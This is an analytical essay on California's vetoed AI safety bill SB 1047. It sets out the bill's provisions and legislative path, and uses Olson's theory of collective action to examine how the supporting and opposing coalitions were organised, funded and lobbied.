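# California's SB 1047 and its successors: how AI safety interests fared against industry lobbying

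## What SB 1047 proposed, and why small groups tend to out-lobby large ones

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In 2025 California enacted SB 53, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a pared-down version of SB 1047.

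The bill would have regulated a few companies, each with a lot of money at stake. It was meant to benefit 39 million Californians, and arguably the rest of the world, but each person stood to gain only a little. Political economists call the first kind of group a concentrated interest and the second a diffuse interest. A well-known theory holds that concentrated interests tend to win such contests even when the diffuse interest has more at stake in total.

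### The final text

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that reached the governor, applied to "covered models". Until 2027, these were models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on additional data) would have become the developer of a new covered model if that training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the computing thresholds every year, while the dollar thresholds would have risen only with inflation. A start-up that spent $20 million training a model from scratch would therefore have had no duties as a developer.

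The precautions were meant to prevent four kinds of "critical harm". The first was mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second was mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for. The third was harm on the same scale caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The fourth was any other grave harm of comparable severity. Harm did not count if the model had only repeated information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in public elsewhere.

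A developer's duties began before training. It had to have cybersecurity suited to the risks, including attacks by sophisticated and well-funded adversaries. It also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, halting the training and every copy or derivative of the model under its control. The shutdown duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, which mattered to companies that publish their models' weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model).

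The bill also required the company to write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test for critical harm, what safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down. The protocol had to be detailed enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it. The company had to put senior staff in charge of the protocol, review it every year, publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request.

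Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care in putting safeguards in place. Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, means taking the precautions a sensible person would take. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

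From 1 January 2026, the bill would have required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance, and to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. An incident could be the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of controls, or a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Owners of large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut that customer off.

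The attorney general would enforce the bill and could sue for damages and court orders. If a violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could also seek a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model just above the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be about $10 million and $30 million. A missed audit that caused no such harm or threat would not carry this penalty.

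The bill would have barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who took concerns to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* explained that existing law mainly protected workers who reported violations of state law, and many of the risks that worried AI company staff involved no such violation. SB 1047 would have protected employees who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had done nothing illegal and the model was too small to be a covered model.

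The Government Operations Agency was to write the rules on thresholds and audits by 1 January 2027 and revise them annually, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have chosen five members: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and infrastructure cybersecurity. The Speaker of the Assembly would have chosen two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee the remaining two members. No member could have held a financial interest in a company that the board regulated.

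The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and smaller companies that could not afford large amounts of computing power. It would preferably have been housed within the University of California. The bill gave a 14-member consortium until 1 January 2026 to deliver a plan for the cluster, but these provisions would have taken effect only if a later state budget funded them.

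### From committee to governor

In California the author of a bill is the legislator who carries it, and a sponsor is an outside organisation that proposes it and works for its passage. The California Budget & Policy Center's *How California Policies Are Made* describes the steps that follow. A bill goes first to one or more policy committees, which consider its substance, and then to the house's appropriations committee, which estimates its cost. Any bill above a low cost threshold ($150,000 in the Assembly, as little as $50,000 in the Senate) generally goes on the suspense file, a holding list. Twice a year the committee goes through the list and announces which bills will advance. Those it holds cannot advance that year, and the chair does not usually say why. SB 1047 was on the Assembly's list on 15 August 2024, one of 315 bills by the chair's count in the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly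 Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024).

A bill that leaves the committee needs a simple majority on the floor, which is 21 votes in the 40-member Senate and 41 in the 80-member Assembly. It then repeats the process in the other house. If the second house amends it, the first must vote to accept the amendments, a step called concurrence. The governor may then sign the bill, let it become law unsigned, or veto it. In 2024 the governor had until 30 September to decide, according to CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce.

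SB 1047 faced at least ten veto points, or stages where one person or body can stop a bill. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, shows that in each house the bill went through two policy committees, an appropriations committee and a floor vote. It then went to the Senate for concurrence and to the governor. Supporters had to win at every stage, because opponents could stop the bill at any one of them. If a bill has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent stages, it has about a 35% chance of passing all ten.

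On paper the governor does not have the last word, since two-thirds of each house can override a veto: 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. SB 1047 had 30 votes in the Senate on concurrence but only 48 in the Assembly. Even a bill with the numbers would have had poor prospects. Of the 189 bills Newsom vetoed in 2024, 170 had passed both houses by more than two-thirds, as CalMatters (2024), a California news organisation, found, and the legislature had not overridden a governor since 1979. (Some accounts give 1980. The lobbyist Chris Micheli (2024), in *Data on California Veto Overrides*, explains the difference: the last override of a whole bill came in July 1979, and the last override of a single budget item in February 1980.)

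Political scientists gave CalMatters two reasons for this restraint. Dan Schnur said that a governor who has been overridden may retaliate by vetoing more bills from the members responsible. Thad Kousser suggested that legislators are often content to let the governor kill a bill so that they don't have to vote against it. An override was even harder in 2024 because the two-year session ended on 30 November. Under the rules set out in *Considering vetoed bills in California* (Micheli 2025), members would have had to recall themselves from recess before then to consider the veto, so in practice the governor alone decided the fate of SB 1047.

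### Olson's argument

A process with many veto points favours groups organised enough to have a lawyer and a lobbyist at each one. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that sharing an interest does not guarantee that people will band together to pursue it, and that large groups usually don't. Before the 1960s, many social scientists had assumed that groups would pursue a common interest much as a single person pursues a personal one.

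In Olson's argument, a favourable law is a collective good, which means that once it passes, every member of the group benefits, even those who did nothing. A member of a very large group therefore has little reason to contribute money. If the others raise enough, the law passes and the member benefits without paying, which is known as free riding. If they fall short, one more contribution will almost certainly not close the gap. Either way, the member does better by keeping the money. Every other member is in the same position, so the group may do nothing at all, even if all its members agree on what they want and how to get it.

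Suppose a good costs C and is worth V to the whole group, and one member receives a fraction F of that value. That member will pay for the good alone if F × V is greater than C. If the members are identical, F is a tenth in a group of ten and a millionth in a group of a million. F also determines how much of the good a willing member will buy. The group as a whole gains from more lobbying until another dollar brings only a dollar of benefit to everyone together, but a single member stops sooner, when another dollar brings only a dollar of personal benefit. So even small groups lobby less than would be best for them, and the shortfall grows with the number of members.

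A large group is also less likely to have a few members with enough at stake to cover the cost between them, and the cost of finding everyone, striking a bargain and running an organisation rises with the number of members. Olson therefore sorted groups into three types. In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains enough to pay for the whole good, so the group will probably get it without any organisation. An "intermediate" group has no such member but is small enough for people to notice who is shirking, and it may or may not succeed. In a "latent" group, nobody notices whether any one person contributes, and the group does not act unless something else prompts it to.

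A selective incentive, in Olson's terms, is a reward or punishment that individuals receive according to whether they did their share. His entry for a dictionary of economics, *collective action* (2008), gives several examples. Trade unions made membership a condition of employment. American farm organisations took their dues out of the rebates that farmers received from associated co-operatives and insurers. Medical and legal associations offered journals, referrals and insurance. Consumers, taxpayers and the unemployed mostly lack such incentives, and Olson noted that there is no major country where most consumers belong to an organisation that works mainly for them. A campaign against AI catastrophes has the same difficulty, because it cannot withhold the protection it wins from people who never joined.

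According to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, Olson's claim became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Stated that flatly, it is too strong, since people do vote, sign petitions and give to causes that will never benefit them. Olson acknowledged part of this in a footnote to his first chapter, where he allowed that the logic could extend to philanthropic and religious organisations but said the theory was not particularly useful for studying them. His reservation is directly relevant to SB 1047 because philanthropic organisations were prominent among the groups that campaigned for it.

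### An invented example

Imagine, using made-up figures, a safety rule that would cost five AI firms $50 million each a year, or $250 million in total. It would spare California's 39 million residents $1 billion a year in expected harm, about $26 each, so its benefits would be four times its cost. Suppose too that either side could decide the matter with a $10 million campaign if the other side didn't run one.

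| | Five firms | 39 million residents |
|---|---|---|
| Total at stake each year | $250 million | $1 billion |
| At stake for each member | $50 million | about $26 |
| Result for one member who wins by paying for the whole campaign | gains $40 million | loses almost $10 million |

Any one of the firms should pay for the campaign even if the other four give nothing. In Olson's terms, the firms are a privileged group because F (0.2) exceeds C/V (0.04). A firm doesn't need to be sure of winning, either. Spending $10 million to protect $50 million makes sense if it lowers the rule's chance of passing by more than 20 percentage points. If the five firms split the cost equally, a drop of more than four points is enough.

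The residents could match the firms' $10 million if everyone gave 26 cents, and each would get back about a hundred times that. But a single resident who gives $10 contributes only a millionth of the campaign. If that buys a millionth of the chance of success, the gift is worth $0.000026 to the giver. The resident may not even learn that the rule exists, since many people value an hour spent reading about it at more than $26. Residents do have votes, which firms lack, but a vote for governor covers hundreds of issues, and a $26 stake in one of them will seldom decide how someone votes.

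The residents are at a further disadvantage because the harm is uncertain. An expected harm of $1 billion a year might be a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of a $100 billion disaster. In most years the rule would then have no visible effect, but the firms would notice their $50 million cost every year.

The example does not show that the firms are wrong, because they would fight the rule just as hard if the harm avoided were really worth $100 million and the rule were a bad one. Opponents of SB 1047 also disputed that its costs would fall on a few large companies. The Markup reported their argument that the threat of liability would discourage companies from releasing AI models free to the public, which would hurt start-ups that build on those models. On that view, both sides included diffuse interests, since the future users of better AI products were as poorly organised as the future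 victims of an accident.

### Policy entrepreneurs, and beneficiaries who cannot take part

Diffuse interests sometimes win. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson pointed to American laws on car safety and clean air that put heavy costs on particular industries for the benefit of nearly everyone. He credited these laws to policy entrepreneurs, meaning politicians, officials or campaigners who act for people who have not organised themselves. They seize on a scandal or disaster, tie the bill to values few will attack in public, and put the industry on the defensive. Ralph Nader's campaign for safer cars in the 1960s is the usual example. The free-rider problem does not stop policy entrepreneurs, because their rewards are personal, such as reputation, higher office or the satisfaction of having helped.

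Olson's theory allows for such people. He observed that a group is more likely to act when its members' stakes are very unequal, and among 39 million people a few may be worried enough, or rich enough, to pay for a campaign that benefits everyone. Wiener fits the description of an entrepreneur well, but SB 1047 did not follow a disaster. Nader could point to people who had died in cars, while the bill's supporters had to argue from harms larger than any AI model had yet caused.

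Some of the people with the most to gain from preventing a catastrophe are in a weaker position than any Californian free rider. Foreigners living abroad cannot vote in California, and federal law bars them from giving to American election campaigns, including state campaigns. Olson called large groups latent because they have power that the right incentive might lead them to use, but people not yet born cannot respond to any incentive. Suppose the rule in the invented example also spared foreigners and future generations $9 billion in expected harm. The total benefit would be ten times as large, but the pressure on a legislator in Sacramento would hardly change. These people depend on others to speak for them, and a spokesman they did not choose may misjudge what they want or trade away their interests to reach a bargain.

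### What the theory predicts for SB 1047

If Olson is right, the large AI developers and their investors should have fought the bill without being recruited, and those with the most to lose should have contributed the most. Support should have come from a determined author and a few organisations funded by large donations, with very little from a mass dues-paying membership. Opponents should have concentrated on the places where few people decide and nobody has to explain the decision, which in California are the suspense file and the governor's office. Under this theory, the bill could therefore win comfortable majorities in floor votes and still be defeated.

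Olson's explanation also predicts that amendments would remove or soften the provisions that cost identifiable companies the most, and that any later law would keep the duties those companies could meet at little expense or had already taken on voluntarily. The order in which the bill's provisions disappeared, and at whose request, is a better test of this explanation than the veto, because a governor who simply thought SB 1047 badly designed would have vetoed it without any lobbying.

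## Who supported the bill, and how they were organised and paid for

The idea for SB 1047 came from people who worked in the AI industry. Wiener told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that staff at AI labs and some start-up founders had asked to talk to him about AI safety, and that he then went to a series of dinners and salons with AI experts. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill and relied on anonymous sources among its supporters, reports that someone asked the author's former girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator. She worked out her pitch in the car on the way to his office, and a few months later she heard that he had taken it to heart.

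Starting a bill takes far less organisation than passing one. A few people worried about AI needed the attention of only one legislator, Wiener, and many of them worked in the city he represented. In September 2023, at the end of the session, he put his ideas into SB 294, an intent bill, which states what the legislature means to do later and imposes no duties. According to The Markup, Wiener said his office began listening to the tech community that autumn. He introduced SB 1047 in February 2024.

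### The three sponsors

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research charity run by the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks. American tax law limits how much a charity may lobby, so many charities set up a sister organisation to do it. The Action Fund was set up only in 2023 and had four employees in 2024, according to its tax return on Siviq, a database of nonprofit filings.

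It could, however, quote the heads of the companies it wanted to regulate. In May 2023 the charity had published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed it, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its April 2024 analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. Hendrycks also argued that the bill required little that was new. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) quoted him telling Bloomberg that most companies were already testing their models to comply with President Biden's 2023 executive order, and that a law would survive if a later president cancelled the order. Donald Trump cancelled the order in January 2025.

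Encode Justice, now called Encode, is a youth organisation that Sneha Revanur founded in 2020, when she was a teenager. According to Astral Codex Ten, it had about a thousand young people across every inhabited continent. That made it the nearest thing to a popular movement among the sponsors, although it had very few voters in any one California district. Sunny Gandhi, who ran its political work, told Goldman that he had not expected such a large counter-offensive against proposals he thought reasonable.

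The third sponsor, Economic Security California Action, had different aims. Its national parent, Economic Security Project Action, campaigns for a guaranteed income and against corporate monopolies, according to its filing on Siviq. It also had more experience in the state. ProPublica's compilation of the group's tax returns, *Economic Security Project Action Inc*, shows that it had employed a California campaign director since at least 2020.

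This group's interests explain why the bill included CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster. The group argued in a letter to the Senate committee that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models, and could favour some customers over others because they owned businesses at different levels of the supply chain. The April version of the bill created the cluster and required cloud companies and developers of covered models to publish their prices and not to discriminate unlawfully between customers.

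Astral Codex Ten reports only that someone apparently made a deal and merged the two agendas' wish lists. The merger gave the safety groups an established progressive ally, and it gave Wiener something to offer universities and small companies that had no particular fear of AI catastrophes. Even the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that opposed the bill, praised CalCompute. But CalCompute was a weak tool for recruiting supporters. It was not what Olson calls a selective incentive, because a university laboratory could have applied for computing time whether or not it had lobbied for the bill.

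### What the other supporters could offer

By April 2024 another 38 organisations had registered their support, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's list. Most were AI safety groups, university clubs, start-ups and small investment funds. Only two clearly drew on a large membership outside the AI world: a district council of the ironworkers' union and the California network of the progressive campaign group Indivisible. Olson's theory predicts this kind of coalition.

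Some supporters wanted a tougher bill. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, asked Wiener to drop the $500 million damage threshold for cyberattacks, because early tests could hardly show whether an attack would exceed it. The threshold stayed in the final text.

**Researchers.** Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, endorsed the bill. Legislators could cite them when critics called the danger science fiction, though eminent researchers also opposed the bill. *In Support of SB 1047*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, backed the bill even though OpenAI, where he had recently worked, officially opposed it. Aaronson added that OpenAI had never offered him equity or asked him to sign an agreement not to criticise it.

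**Employees.** People inside the companies could tell legislators things they had no other way to learn, and in June 2024 this changed the bill. More than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and that existing whistleblower law did too little to protect employees. Later that month, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a hearing on the bill, opened with three paragraphs of the letter.

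The committee recommended stronger whistleblower protections, and its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, helped to add them. The timing was good because Vox had just reported that OpenAI made departing staff choose between signing a promise not to criticise the company and losing stock options worth up to millions of dollars. OpenAI said it had since dropped those terms. The companies also put up little resistance to the new protections. The Markup found that Meta, Microsoft and Google wrote little about whistleblowers in their long letters to lawmakers about the bill.

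Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI earlier that year, told The Markup that in 2022 Microsoft had released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the approval that internal safety rules required. He believed that SB 1047 would have prevented the release or led an employee to report it promptly. It is doubtful that the bill would have prevented it. According to Wiener's own statement to the Senate committee, the largest models trained by early 2024 had probably used about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold, so its testing and safety duties would not have applied to a model from 2022. The case is better evidence for Kokotajlo's broader point that companies under commercial pressure may not follow their own procedures.

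On 9 September, after the legislature had passed the bill, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI wrote to Newsom asking him to sign it. They warned that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as easier access to biological weapons, and said companies could feasibly test for them. Signatories still working at OpenAI, Google or Meta took a personal risk by publicly contradicting their employers, which a purely self-interested free rider would not have done. The signatories were a small minority of the thousands of people who worked at these companies.

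SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, had members in California, some of them famous, and influence in Sacramento. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reported that more than a hundred Hollywood figures, including Shonda Rhimes and Mark Hamill, came out for the bill in the week before the veto. In a passage reprinted by Astral Codex Ten, Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed SB 1047, complained that Encode Justice had recruited these actors although they knew little about catastrophic risk. He wrote that some dismissed this risk altogether and would support anything that hurt AI. He feared that the safety movement would become one more left-wing cause if it kept building such alliances.

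A politician deciding whether to please a union may not care why its members want a bill. But Ball's complaint points to a practical weakness in the alliance. The actors worried mainly about AI copies of their faces and voices, and by late September they had already won protections against those. Newsom could therefore give the union much of what it wanted without signing SB 1047.

**Elon Musk**, who owned xAI, a company likely to build covered models, endorsed the bill but called the decision a "tough call". Astral Codex Ten considered his support valuable because nobody could accuse him of being against technology or in favour of the nanny state. He was not neutral, since he was suing OpenAI, a competitor. He had also endorsed Trump for president in July, which probably made his opinion count for less with a Democratic governor. Anthropic, another likely target of the bill, negotiated amendments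 but did not formally endorse it, according to Brice.

### The money

The two sponsors with the most detailed public accounts both grew quickly in the year of the campaign.

| | Revenue, 2023 | Revenue, 2024 | Spending, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $0.7 million | $3.6 million | $2.4 million |
| Economic Security Project Action | $2.5 million | $4.6 million | $3.6 million |

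According to its return on Siviq, the Action Fund spent $501,237 on outside lobbyists, $476,914 on lawyers, $765,098 on other outside services, about $570,000 on staff and $164 on advertising. Hendrycks, its president, took no salary. The fund had no members or local chapters, and it raised $3.5 million in contributions while spending only about $25,000 on fundraising, which suggests that the money came from a few large donors. The public copy of the return omits donors' names.

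It is harder to establish how much of this the sponsors spent on SB 1047. The Action Fund also lobbied in Washington, so the $501,237 is a ceiling on what it paid outside lobbyists in Sacramento. Economic Security Project Action ran campaigns across the country on several subjects. The two groups spent a total of $6 million in 2024, and the amount they spent on the bill must be well below that. State lobbying reports don't have to show how much was spent on each bill. LAist, a Los Angeles news site, found that Google's report for the third quarter of 2024 listed more than 30 bills without breaking down the spending.

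More is known about who paid for the Action Fund's parent charity. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a summary of tax filings, lists $13 million in grants to the charity in 2023 and 2024. About 70% came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures gives mainly on the advice of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Another $2.5 million came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages charitable accounts for wealthy donors, so the original donors are unknown. OpenAI's nonprofit gave $333,333 in 2024, the year OpenAI urged Newsom to veto the bill.

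These grants supported the charity's work as a whole, most of which was not lobbying, but they show that the organisation behind the bill's leading safety sponsor depended heavily on one couple's fortune. Economic Security Project Action also had a wealthy patron, its chair Chris Hughes, another co-founder of Facebook.

### Whether the safety side was a concentrated interest too

Opponents of the bill emphasised these connections. In Pirate Wires, a technology publication hostile to the bill, *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* argued that its supporters were a small part of the AI world and that almost everyone relevant outside effective altruism opposed it. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and many of its members prioritise preventing human extinction. Garry Tan, who runs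 the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote "EA just doing EA things" in response to a list of supporters with ties to the movement, including groups that the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had funded.

Pirate Wires overstated the case, since an anti-monopoly group had sponsored the bill from the start and the ironworkers were on the April list. But the safety groups did form a tight network, with the same few donors, employers and ideas. Nathan Calvin, for example, was the Action Fund's senior policy counsel in 2024 and later became Encode's general counsel. The network's policy views also differed from those of the average Californian. Pirate Wires pointed out that the Center for AI Safety had earlier proposed strict rules for models trained with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of SB 1047's threshold. Suspicion about the funding lasted well beyond the veto, and in 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed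 several nonprofits, including Encode.

Critics also accused Hendrycks of a financial conflict of interest. He had co-founded Gray Swan, a start-up that sells security testing for AI models, and he was promoting a bill that would require developers to test their models and hire outside auditors. He would profit if the law created more business for firms like his, and that would have made him an ordinary concentrated interest.

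Hendrycks responded in July 2024 by giving up his shares, though he remained an adviser to xAI. Astral Codex Ten, a blog written by an admirer, valued the shares at about $20 million, but any figure for a young private company is a rough estimate. The divestment is good evidence that he did not back the bill only to make money, since few people with that motive would give up such a large stake. It has no bearing on whether mandatory audits were a good idea, and it could not resolve the complaint that a few like-minded people had appointed themselves to speak for the public.

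But a small group is not necessarily a concentrated interest. The safety side had few donors, yet most of the benefit they sought would have gone to other people. If SB 1047 had prevented a disaster, Moskovitz would have benefited no more than anyone else. A donor who believes AI could kill everyone thinks his own life is at stake, but he thinks the same of everyone else's, so the belief gives him no reason to want the law that others don't share. If Olson is right about large groups, ruling out wealthy patrons would leave the public with almost no one to hire a lobbyist for it.

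However, the donors Tallinn and Moskovitz had both invested in Anthropic in 2021. SB 1047 would have imposed costs on Anthropic, so the simplest reading is that they were funding support for a law against their own financial interest. A skeptic could argue that Anthropic already did much of what the bill required, and that the law would have cost its less careful rivals more. The funding records don't show which effect would have been larger.

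The critics have a stronger case on accountability. A philanthropist who misjudges the public's interests may never find out, and the public cannot dismiss him, whereas a company that misjudges its own interests loses money and so has reason to correct the mistake. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund had a board of two. Its 2024 tax return gave its purpose as reducing "societal-scale risks" from AI, but its website now describes its aims as maintaining American leadership in AI and guarding against threats to national security. The people it had claimed to protect had no vote on the change. Opinion polls were a partial check, because they could show whether Californians wanted a law like the one their self-appointed representatives were seeking.

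It has become harder to argue that the money was disinterested as the sums have grown. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safety rules and is tied to three election committees, says it has raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). That is more than thirteen times what the two SB 1047 sponsors spent on all their work in 2024, and $20 million of it came from Anthropic.

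## Who opposed the bill, and how they campaigned

The Senate Judiciary Committee listed 41 supporters and nine opponents of SB 1047 for its hearing on 2 April 2024, and all nine opponents were business or trade associations. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* records that the full Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1, with seven members absent. By the end of August, more than 150 organisations and individuals opposed the bill, outnumbering supporters by more than three to one, according to a Senate tally cited in Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*.

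| | Registered supporters | Registered opponents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | 41 | 9 |
| 18 June | 39 | 19 |
| Late August | less than a third of the opponents' number | more than 150 |

The June figures come from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection and omit four groups whose position depended on amendments. Each name on these lists counts once, so a start-up with two employees counts as much as Google. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which backed the bill, told Pluribus News that investors had mobilised a network of AI companies and made the opposition look larger than it was among the public.

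### Why the opposition came late

Technology trade associations, whose work includes watching the legislature, had opposed the bill since Wiener unveiled it in February, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. The Chamber of Progress (2024), for example, wrote to the Senate on 11 March that the bill would limit competition and slow innovation. Start-ups probably had few people in Sacramento to warn them about the bill. Even OpenAI hired its first lobbyist there only that spring, the public broadcaster KQED reported.

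In June Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), said that founders and investors felt "blindsided". Wiener (2024) replied on 1 July that he had published an outline in September 2023 and that the incubator Y Combinator was among the first organisations he had asked for comments. Both accounts may be true, since the founders Y Combinator funds might not have heard about the bill.

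The protests grew even though the bill had come to cover fewer companies. The version before the Senate committee in April had no $100 million threshold and covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. Before training, a developer had to swear that the model would have no dangerous capabilities or else adopt a long list of safeguards. By early June the bill had its $100 million threshold, but it was also more likely to become law. Most people in a large group will not read a bill until it looks likely to affect them, and a 32-1 vote was a strong sign that this one might.

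### What each group had at stake

Google and Meta, both likely to train covered models, openly opposed the bill. Local News Matters (2024) quoted Google's warning to lawmakers that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". Meta wrote that the bill would deter innovation. It had another reason to object because it published its models' weights for others to use. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said that Meta would be fine without open-source AI but that start-ups would "just die".

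OpenAI took no public position until mid-August. On 21 August its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill, copied to the governor and the whole Assembly. OpenAI (2024) argued that weapons risks were a matter of national security, that the relevant experts worked for the federal government, and that states competing for them would spread scarce talent too thinly. Kwon also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Wiener answered that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He was nearly right, as Kwon objected to state agencies enforcing the safety protocols but did not argue that any of the required precautions was unreasonable.

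The federal policies Kwon praised were a weak substitute for the bill, though his argument about federal expertise is serious. The policies were voluntary commitments, an executive order that Trump cancelled five months later, and three bills in Congress. Kwon said the bills would support a federal AI safety institute, research computing and education, and he mentioned no duties on developers. He also suggested that states could usefully legislate on bias in hiring, but KQED listed OpenAI among the technology companies that lobbied against a California bill on AI discrimination that year.

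Microsoft was the least committed of the four. One of its lobbyists told Lovely, a journalist who favoured the bill, that the company was officially neutral but would prefer a national law (*California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, 2024). Lovely pointed out that companies could also let their trade associations oppose the bill for them. TechNet had registered its opposition by April, and its members included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Anthropic. AI companies whose chief executives had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk could therefore benefit from the opposition without publicly contradicting themselves.

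**Investors** campaigned more loudly than most of the companies the bill would have bound. On Olson's theory, those with the most to lose should do the most. Venture capital firms train no frontier models, but their stakes in many AI companies can add up. a16z had over $35 billion in committed capital, and its funds held investments in nearly a hundred AI developers. A single start-up has too small a stake to pay for a campaign in Sacramento, but a fund that owns part of a hundred start-ups gets a share of the benefit to each, which can make the campaign worth its cost. Y Combinator was in a similar position, since about half the young companies it supported worked on AI.

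In June, Y Combinator sent a letter from founders that its head of public policy, Luther Lowe, called the voice of "Little Tech". Investors had an interest in small companies, but Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) also had interests in large ones. The journalist Garrison Lovely noted that a16z had invested in OpenAI and that its co-founder Marc Andreessen sat on Meta's board.

Other business associations had much less at stake. By June the opponents included title insurers, fuel retailers and an association of manufacturers, none of them likely to train a $100 million model. The California Chamber of Commerce wrote on behalf of a coalition, which an established association could join with very little effort. Even after Wiener amended the bill in August, CalChamber told Assembly members in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix it. National groups joined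 in once the bill approached the governor. The NVCA (2024), which represents venture capital firms, asked Newsom to veto it, as did NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, in a joint letter with free-market groups.

**Founders, open-source developers and academics** were diffuse interests. A researcher who downloads a free model seldom benefits enough to hire a lobbyist to protect access to such models. Academics in the University of California system signed an open letter against the bill. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, and Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of the software company Databricks, also opposed it.

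The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, often called the "godmother of AI", wrote in *Fortune* that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate the open-source community. Lovely reported that a16z had recently invested in her AI start-up, valued at about $1 billion, and that the article did not mention this. Readers should have known about the investment, and legislators should not have counted her and a16z as two independent voices. The investment does not show that she wrote for money, since researchers without that connection made the same argument.

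Open-source developers relied on wealthy patrons much as the safety movement did, as Olson's theory would predict for both. The complaint about accountability also applies to both, since no open-source developer had elected a16z, and its first duty was to its own investors.

### How they campaigned

Ghaffary (2024) reported for Bloomberg that by late August OpenAI, Y Combinator and a16z all had registered lobbyists working on the bill. According to *Lies and deception*, Lovely's co-written attack on a16z's campaign, the firm had hired one of Newsom's closest advisers. Such a hire would make more sense for lobbying the governor than for lobbying 120 legislators. Adam Kovacevich, chief executive of another opponent, the Chamber of Progress, told Pluribus News that he expected a veto because the governor saw the technology industry as a "crown jewel" of the state's economy.

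Much of the campaign was public. Y Combinator gathered its founders' signatures on a letter in under 48 hours, according to the Politico newsletter *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports that over 140 companies signed. Y Combinator already had a relationship with all of them, so it avoided most of the organising work that Olson thought would keep large groups inactive. Signing was free, and some founders may have wanted to please an important investor.

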